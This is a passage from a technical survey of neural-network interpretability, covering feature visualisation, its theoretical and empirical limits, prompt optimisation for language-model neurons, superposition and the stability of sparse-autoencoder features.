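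Olah and colleagues checked a family of units in InceptionV1 in this way, which they call curve detectors. Photographs that strongly activate one of these units contain curves at a particular angle, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain imperfect curves or curves at slightly different angles. The unit also responds to drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the unit's response weakened and the unit for the next angle began to respond. These tests don't rule out a rare second trigger, but they are much better evidence that the unit detects curves than a row of similar-looking top images.

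### Whether the network uses the unit

Even a perfect description of what a unit detects covers only the path from the input to the unit. In the toy tiger network, $h_1$ is active when stripes and fur add up to more than 1. If someone set both weights leading out of $h_1$ to zero, this description would still be true, but $h_1$ would no longer affect either class score. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish such input-based explanations from output-based ones, which describe how the output changes with the unit's activation. They consider both equally important. Evidence for one kind is only weak evidence for the other. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether the GPT-2 XL neurons had the causal role their descriptions suggested, and found little or no effect. Bau and colleagues likewise treated the role of airplane, snow and tree units in scene classification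 as a separate question and investigated it by switching units off.

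## Visualisation by optimisation: the input that a unit or class responds to most

Visualisation by optimisation, also called activation maximisation or feature visualisation, constructs a new input that makes a chosen target as large as possible. A search through a collection of photographs, by contrast, can find only images that already exist. Neuroscientists study brain cells in a similar way, by looking for the "preferred stimuli" that make a cell fire strongly, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

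The main argument for constructing an input is that photographs show what activates a unit together with things that merely accompany it. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes, and dogs' eyes rarely appear without a face around them. An optimisation search can produce any image, and nothing drives it to add the face unless the face raises the activation.

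### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, applied this idea to hidden units. They kept the trained weights fixed and looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\lVert x \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Fixing this size at $\rho$ keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. The search has five steps:

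1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial h/\partial x$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
4. Rescale the image so that $\lVert x \rVert$ equals the average for the training images.
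5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Erhan and colleagues used the unit's weighted sum before the activation function as $h$. In the toy tiger network, this would let a search for $h_1$ start from an all-zero input, because the weighted sum still has the gradient (1, 0, 1) when the ReLU outputs zero.

They tested the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. For each unit they started from nine different random images, and to their surprise most of the nine searches ended in roughly the same pattern. Each pattern also activated its own unit much more than most others. They concluded that the pattern characterised the unit well, which is reasonable if the activation has only one peak.

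### Keeping the image natural

On larger networks, the same search mostly produces noise. The resulting images are full of fine-grained patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real life, and *Feature Visualization* compares them to optical illusions. Pooling layers and filters that skip positions seem to be part of the cause, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Much of the work between 2009 and 2017 therefore went into regularisation, which means penalties and other restrictions that favour natural-looking images.

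In an early restriction on the image, Simonyan and colleagues penalised large pixel values in 2013. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, and Nguyen's group blurred the image during the search. Both methods reduce noise but also weaken genuine edges. In the same year Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka shifted the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive a small shift could build up. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new restrictions to get more recognisable pictures.

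In 2016 Nguyen's group restricted the search to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, could produce. The results look almost like photographs, but a viewer can't easily tell whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator.

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* (2017) doesn't need a generator. It takes 2,560 steps, and before each one it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. It adjusts the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the image rather than adjusting individual pixels. This affects which local peak the search is likely to reach, but not which image has the highest activation.

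The resulting image depends partly on how tightly researchers choose to restrict the search. With no restriction, they get noise. The tightest restriction would accept only photographs from a dataset, and eyes and faces would then always occur together again.

### One algorithm, several targets

Only the quantity in step 2 changes when a researcher wants to explain a different part of the network.

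| Target | Quantity that the search increases |
|---|---|
| Neuron | The activation of one channel at one position |
| Feature map | The activations of one channel at all positions, added up |
| Layer | The squares of all the activations in the layer, added up |
| Class score | The score $S_c$ of class $c$ |

For a neuron, the gradient is zero outside the patch of the image that affects it, so the search leaves the rest of the image as noise. For a feature map, the pattern can appear anywhere. The layer objective, known as DeepDream, targets the whole layer. It squares each activation $a$, and the derivative of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the derivative of $a$, so stronger activations have more weight in the gradient and the search exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to. For a class, researchers usually maximise the score instead of the probability, because the probability can also rise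 when other classes' scores fall.

One image may show only part of what a unit responds to, so *Feature Visualization* generates several at once and adds a term to the objective that favours differences between them. For one unit, optimising a single image produced two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Varied sets can also reveal polysemantic units, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars.

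### One point on a curve

A successful search finds one input at which the target is high, but it doesn't show how fast the target falls as the input moves away from it. Consider two functions on the interval from 0 to 1, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x^9$. Both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so a visualisation of the best and worst inputs would be the same for both. But $f(0.8) = 0.8$, while $g(0.8)$ is about 0.13. If $x$ measured how much a photograph resembles pure fur, a unit that computes $f$ would respond to anything moderately furry, while one that computes $g$ would respond only weakly until $x$ was close to 1.

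Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) formalised this problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. Suppose a visualisation shows a user the exact inputs at which a function is lowest and highest, along with its values there, $m$ and $M$, and the user wants to predict the function at other inputs. If the user always guesses the midpoint, $(m + M)/2$, the error is at most half the range, $(M - m)/2$. They proved that for neural networks, and for several simpler kinds of function, no way of using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For every function of that kind, there is another with the same visualisation on which the user's method is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

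The proof uses two functions that both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. The first, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, rises to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. A tiny network can compute either function. At $x = 0.5$ their values are 0 and 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

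Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether knowing more about the function would help.

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user reliably predict its value? | Can the user reliably tell whether the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its expected error | No | No |
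| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions the guaranteed error is smaller, a quarter of the range instead of half. The row on weighted sums differs from the earlier result, where a linear model's maximising input was its rescaled weight vector, because the two searches limit the image differently. Geirhos and colleagues let each input vary between 0 and 1, so the functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ can both have their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), even though at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. With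 a penalty on the size of the input, the maximising input would show the weights and would therefore differ between the two functions.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that visualisations of real units usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how often training produces functions with misleading visualisations, although their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. They also note that the argument applies to a handful of top-activating photographs, because two functions can agree on those and differ elsewhere.

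There is some preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units in InceptionV1, people predicted a unit's behaviour better when its gradient kept nearly the same direction over the first steps of the optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in angle and people's scores). But a second measure of simplicity, based on how straight the whole optimisation path was, showed no relation to people's scores.

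### Different activations for the same class

A visualisation could also mislead by raising the target through different hidden units from the ones that photographs activate. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 with ten randomly chosen classes and ten visualisations of each class score. At every layer, they correlated the activations from a visualisation with those from photographs of the same class. They rescaled the results so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

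In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, which means that a visualisation and photographs of the same class activated units no more similarly than photographs of two unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers would be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in texture. But the middle layers contain units that respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate many of the same units there as a photograph does.

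Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The conclusion is fair for the class scores they tested, but their experiment didn't cover visualisations of hidden units. The visualisations may still correctly show which input raises a class score most. The researchers also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

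### A test with people

If visualisations isolate the cause of a unit's activation, they should help people predict how the unit will respond when part of an image is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), using 323 crowdworkers and units from nine layers of InceptionV1.

They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. To help them, all but one group saw nine reference images for the unit. Depending on the group, these were visualisations, top-activating photographs,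 a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

People who saw visualisations chose correctly in 68% of cases, compared with 60% for people who had no reference images. Other kinds of reference image, including ordinary photographs, gave 66 to 67%, and the differences from visualisations were not statistically significant.

Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, regardless of the unit, would have scored 63%. Lack of effort or expertise doesn't seem to explain the result, since two of the researchers took the test and scored 69% with visualisations and 73% with photographs.

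These findings weaken the main argument for constructing images, because the task tested the ability that visualisations were supposed to improve. But the test was narrow, using patches of one size and shape on photographs that already activated the unit strongly. Accuracy also varied a lot between units. The result is compatible with the theorem, since people can guess correctly for particular units even though the visualisation can't guarantee correct guesses.

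### Beyond a single maximum

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence such as photographs. For the dog-fur unit, for example, the visualisations suggested fur, and photographs then provided a check. Putting the two side by side may not be enough, because in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw both did no better than the group that saw only photographs.

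*Feature Accentuation* addresses the problem of unnatural activations by editing a real photograph instead of starting from noise. On a version of Geirhos and colleagues' similarity test, its images resembled photographs of the target class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. This is partly because the method penalises changes to a hidden layer's activations; when the researchers removed the penalty, the similarity dropped.

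They also tested whether the edited images help people when a photograph activates a unit for an unusual reason. Participants chose which of two images similar to such a photograph activated the unit strongly. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with top-activating photographs and 58.4% with accentuated images. The improvement over photographs is small, and accentuation explains only why a unit responds to one particular image. The penalty could also hide a misleading cue if showing it would require changing the original image a lot.

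A more radical change is to give up the single best image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an image at the very peak is usually untypical of the images that activate a feature. They instead draw many images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ among natural images, $s(x)$ is the target's activation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high activations. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

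This approach can distinguish $x$ from $x^9$. Suppose that all values between 0 and 1 are equally common and $\beta = 5$. Inputs near 0.8 would then appear about 37% as often as inputs near 1 for $f(x) = x$, but only about 1% as often for $g(x) = x^9$. A viewer who saw enough samples would notice that the second unit is much more selective.

Zhou and colleagues draw the images with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and adjust each step with the gradient of the activation. They tested the method on 100 features from the vision network DINOv3. Human raters saw four images per feature and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the set conveyed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a recent form of activation maximisation and 1.95 for a method that steers the generator with text prompts.

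The ratings are good evidence that the images are easier to interpret, but they don't show that the concept people see is the right one. Zhou and colleagues warn that favouring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network uses. The method is also slower than ordinary activation maximisation.

### Prompts that activate a language model

The update in step 3 doesn't work directly on text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. One solution is to optimise the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model, as *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) does for single neurons. But the result may not match any real word, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose most of the activation.

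Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search through real tokens instead. The gradient suggests which replacements might raise the activation, the model then runs on a selection of them, and the best prompts go into the next round. Their objective is

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,H(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the target's value on prompt $t$ and $H(t)$ measures how improbable the prompt is, on average per token, according to a language model. The second term does the job of the penalties on unnatural images. The method keeps several prompts with different values of $\lambda$, so a researcher can choose between fluent prompts and stronger but stranger ones. As with images, the target can be a neuron, an output score or a direction.

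One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to the misspelling "exmaple". The optimisation search also found that combinations like "i.e. for example" activated it more than either phrase alone, which a search through ordinary text would probably have missed. Like top-activating photographs, the strongest prompts give an incomplete picture of what a neuron responds to. Many unrelated prompts also activated this one, at levels up to 5.

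The searches also gave much less consistent results than Erhan and colleagues' nine starts. Across 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation each run reached varied from 2.4 to 10.2. A low result may therefore mean only that the search got stuck.

More recent work often targets features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that construct text, describes these features as more precise targets than neurons. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compared search methods on 486 such features from the language model Gemma 2 2B. The paper's own method, which keeps several groups of prompts apart to avoid settling too early on variations of one idea, reached a higher activation than a standard gradient-guided search on 70.4% of the features.

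Cardoso and colleagues also questioned whether prompts need to be fluent. In the standard search, strong fluency penalties lowered the activations, and a moderate penalty didn't make the prompts noticeably easier for human raters to interpret. Even without a penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer (a correlation of 0.645), and most of the prompts that exceeded the activation of the best dataset example showed an understandable pattern. However, the raters could see an explanation of each feature and its top examples, and it is easier to recognise a known pattern in a jumbled prompt than to work out an unknown feature from the prompt alone.

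## Learned features that are spread over many units

Each feature that Cardoso and colleagues searched for is a pattern across many units of Gemma 2, rather than a single neuron. A separate network learned these patterns from Gemma's activations. Researchers study such patterns because some units are polysemantic. If cats and car fronts activate the same unit, some combination of that unit with others might still respond to cats alone. Papers call these combinations "features", but they also use the word for several other things.

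### Four meanings of "feature"

Suppose unit A in a layer responds to striped fur and leaves, and unit B in the same layer responds to striped fur and wheels. Whether the layer has a feature for striped fur depends on what "feature" means.

| Meaning of "feature" | Striped fur in this layer |
|---|---|
| A property of the input | Present in every photograph that shows striped fur, whatever the network does with it |
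| A unit | Not a feature, because neither unit responds to striped fur alone |
| A direction | A feature, if A plus B is high for striped fur and low for leaves or wheels |
| An element of a learned dictionary | A feature only if the method that built the dictionary included it |

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any. The first counts any function of the input, so it includes "cat plus car", which looks more like a mixture of two features. The second counts only properties that people understand, so it excludes a chemical structure that a protein model has learned but chemists have not discovered. They settled on the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Joshi and colleagues use a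 purely geometric definition, in which a feature is a subspace, such as a line or a plane, in activation space. Whether that subspace means anything to a person is a separate question for experiments.

### Three features in two units

Elhage and colleagues' main subject is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Only two directions can be at right angles in a two-unit layer, but three can be 120 degrees apart. Let the activations of A and B be negative as well as positive, and suppose that each feature on its own produces these values:

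$$\text{fur} = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad \text{wheels} = (-0.97,\ 0.26), \qquad \text{leaves} = (0.26,\ -0.97).$$

Unit A is positive for fur and leaves, and unit B is positive for fur and wheels, so both look polysemantic. The next layer measures how much fur is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the fur direction and adding the products. A photograph with only fur gives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, or about 1. The same photograph gives −0.5 for wheels and for leaves. This false reading is called interference, and it equals the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A ReLU after the reading turns −0.5 into zero, so the interference does no harm here.

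| Photograph contains | Activations of A and B | Readings for fur, wheels and leaves after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fur and wheels | (−0.26, 0.97) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Fur, wheels and leaves | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| None of them | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme fails when features occur together. Two features that occur together halve each other's readings, and all three together cancel completely. But superposition causes few of these errors when features are rare. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of photographs, about 99% of the photographs that contain any of them contain only one.

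Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their interference is positive (about 0.31). ReLU alone doesn't remove this interference, but adding a negative bias can. Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

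A real layer with thousands of units has room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Superposition would also explain why polysemantic units are common. However, Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of their toy networks' behaviour carries over to real ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

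If a real layer stores features in superposition, a researcher can record its activations but doesn't know the features' directions or how many there are. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find these directions. The idea builds on decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out in their history of the field.

The SAE receives the layer's activations as a list $a$ of $n$ numbers. Its encoder turns them into a longer list $z$ of $m$ numbers, most of which are zero:

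$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from $z$:

$$\hat{a} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction in the layer, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the biases to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j,$$

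while the network under study stays fixed. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours explaining each input with few active elements, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The directions must have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making $z$ tiny and the directions long. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values of $z$ for each input.

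An SAE can make errors even when its dictionary is right. Suppose an SAE for the two-unit layer has learned the directions for fur, wheels and leaves exactly, uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, and has biases of zero. For a photograph with only fur, $z$ is (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. For one with fur and wheels, $z$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The reconstruction has the same direction as $a$ but half its length, so the squared error is a quarter of the squared length of $a$.

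An "SAE feature" is one element of the trained dictionary. It consists of a direction, $d_j$, and a rule in the encoder for when the element is active. It has one activation per input, so researchers describe and test it as they do a neuron. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active elements. It does not refer to concepts, though researchers hope the elements will turn out to be meaningful.

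### What the reconstruction leaves out

A list of active SAE features omits the difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$, which may also affect the network's output. Papers usually report how much of the variance in the activations the SAE explains, but this figure can be misleadingly high. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. But about 99.9% of the variance in that layer lay along a single direction, because of a few very large activations that depend little on the text. Outside that direction, the SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained.

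The two percentages are consistent. If one direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is $1/(1-w)$ times the reported figure. For Qwen this factor was about 890. Across all the models Delisle and Tan tested, the standard SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

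### Larger dictionaries contain different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features are the network's own building blocks. If they were, a larger dictionary should eventually settle on a fixed set. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into simpler ones.

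To test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a complete set of features, researchers trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If an added feature lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature SAE. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed the activations noticeably worse wherever that feature was active.

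Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six dictionary elements can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine elements, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, using both to describe a blue square gives a penalty of $2\lambda$, while using a single "blue square" element gives a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\lambda$ (about $1.41\lambda$). Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the nine combined elements only because of the penalty, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

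Something similar seems to happen in practice. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with a dictionary of 2,304 elements, to reconstruct the directions of 49,152 features in a GPT-2 SAE. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into elements for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such elements, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of each feature may not reduce to these elements.

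### The same data, different features

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size deliberately, but its starting weights are random. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets these weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the two SAEs' features one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

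By this standard the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a single training run misses some interpretable features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1.

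How often separately trained SAEs find the same features depends heavily on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. About 52% of the features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. For SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, at similar sparsity, 81% were stable and fewer than 1% unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. Agreement between runs does not prove that a feature is the network's own, since a penalty that favours "blue square" could favour it in every run.

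More training helped only up to a point. The unstable share of the TopK features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Subspaces recur more often than single features

When a feature fails to reappear, the new SAE may still represent the same information with different directions, just as different pairs of perpendicular axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The directions of the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones, and the main dimensions from one training run also captured most of the unstable features' directions in other runs.

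They then built artificial activations for which they knew the true features. Of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the SAEs found roughly the same plane. This shows that a shared plane is enough to make features unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real network.

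For many purposes the unstable features may not matter much. They were active less often, and 39% of their descriptions concerned fragments of words, compared with 11% for stable features. Switching them off also harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off stable features, even when the researchers switched off four times as many to compensate for the fact that they were active less often.

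The most important features are an exception. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the language model predicted text without them. In five models, including GPT-2, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, whereas 19 to 27 of a random 50 would have had none. The single dominant direction was again largely responsible. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features whose other components cancel. Removing one feature spoils the cancellation and makes the model's predictions much worse.

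Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so the change corrects the ranking but leaves most of the disagreement between seeds.

### Carrying a feature from one dictionary to another

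Similar directions don't guarantee that two features do the same thing, because they may be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared their effects instead. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that turn an image into lists of numbers. Li removed one SAE feature and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output, then separately removed the matching feature of an SAE with another seed and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error of the match is

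$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A matching feature with the right effect at half strength would only just pass.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
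| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, so the matches that passed are very unlikely to be accidents. But in DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder weight similarities both above 0.7 still failed. Studies that identify shared features by direction alone may therefore overstate how often those features are interchangeable.

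Li also tried to replace a feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. When no single feature was a close match, the sum almost never worked, and at most 11 pairs passed in any setting. One might expect it to work often if the two SAEs only used different axes for the same plane. A shared subspace therefore doesn't mean that a researcher can translate an edit from one dictionary into another. Li's networks were different from the GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, so the two results are compatible.

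### Comparisons with random baselines

Making part of the process random is another way to test how much of a result comes from the method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data in which each sample mixed about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

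They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of the weights tied to their random starting values. In their headline comparison on four standard tests, these baselines came close to ordinary SAEs:

| Test | Baseline with partly random weights | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
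| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baseline that did best on reconstruction and on changing facts was only partly random. Training could move each decoder direction up to about 37 degrees from its random start, so more than a third of a direction's squared length could come from training. With completely fixed directions, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs, and the evidence supports no more than that.

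In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself. In many settings, SAEs trained on models with random weights received description scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. A network with random weights still carries information about which words are in the text, so some features will presumably match simple descriptions. Stability is more informative here. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, though the description scores could still be high.

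### How interpretable vision SAEs are

Researchers often judge vision SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity without checking whether people can understand the features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested all 27 combinations of three types of SAE, three image encoders and three collections of photographs. They cut each photograph into a 4-by-4 grid and had a model caption each piece. They then used the captions as text to describe and score each feature, much as Bills and colleagues did with neurons. A language model wrote the description from five photographs that strongly activated the feature, then predicted the activations on ten more, five strongly activating and five random. The score is again a correlation, so a perfect description would get 1.

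| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Variance explained | Average description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one at a time) | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

Every SAE reconstructed the activations well, but no combination's descriptions had an average score above 0.43. The description score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures, including one designed to detect features with a single meaning. A researcher could easily choose an SAE by one of these measures and reject the same SAE by another.

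The low scores have several possible causes. A short caption omits much of what is in a picture, so a clear visual feature could score badly because the caption doesn't mention it. Two of the three types were also hardly sparse, with a fifth of the features active in one and half in the other, and the sparse type scored best. However, Oikarinen and colleagues found that testing on a mixture of strongly activating and random images tends to overrate descriptions that are too broad, so the true scores could be even lower.

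To check the score against human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to do the language model's task for two features, "branches" and "water". The people and the model tended to succeed on the same images, with a correlation of 0.62 over 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the agreement could be slight or very close. The model predicted both features better than the average participant.

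### Useful without being unique

These results count against the idea that an SAE simply lists features already present in the network. They don't show that SAE features are arbitrary, since many recur in nearly every run, and those that match most reliably between runs have the same effect on the output. The network and the method both seem to shape the features, in proportions that vary with the layer, SAE type and dictionary size.

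Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Two SAEs can divide the same activations differently and both be accurate. Someone who wants to know whether a network distinguishes striped from plain fur needs one direction that does so reliably, even if another SAE has separate features for tigers and tabbies.

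Joshi and colleagues argue that usefulness is not enough, and that researchers should also state which alternative descriptions their evidence cannot rule out. They point to proofs that no method can recover the underlying variables from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Additional data can narrow the alternatives. For example, the sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of examples that differ in some concepts, and under its assumptions it provably recovers those concepts up to their order and scale. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

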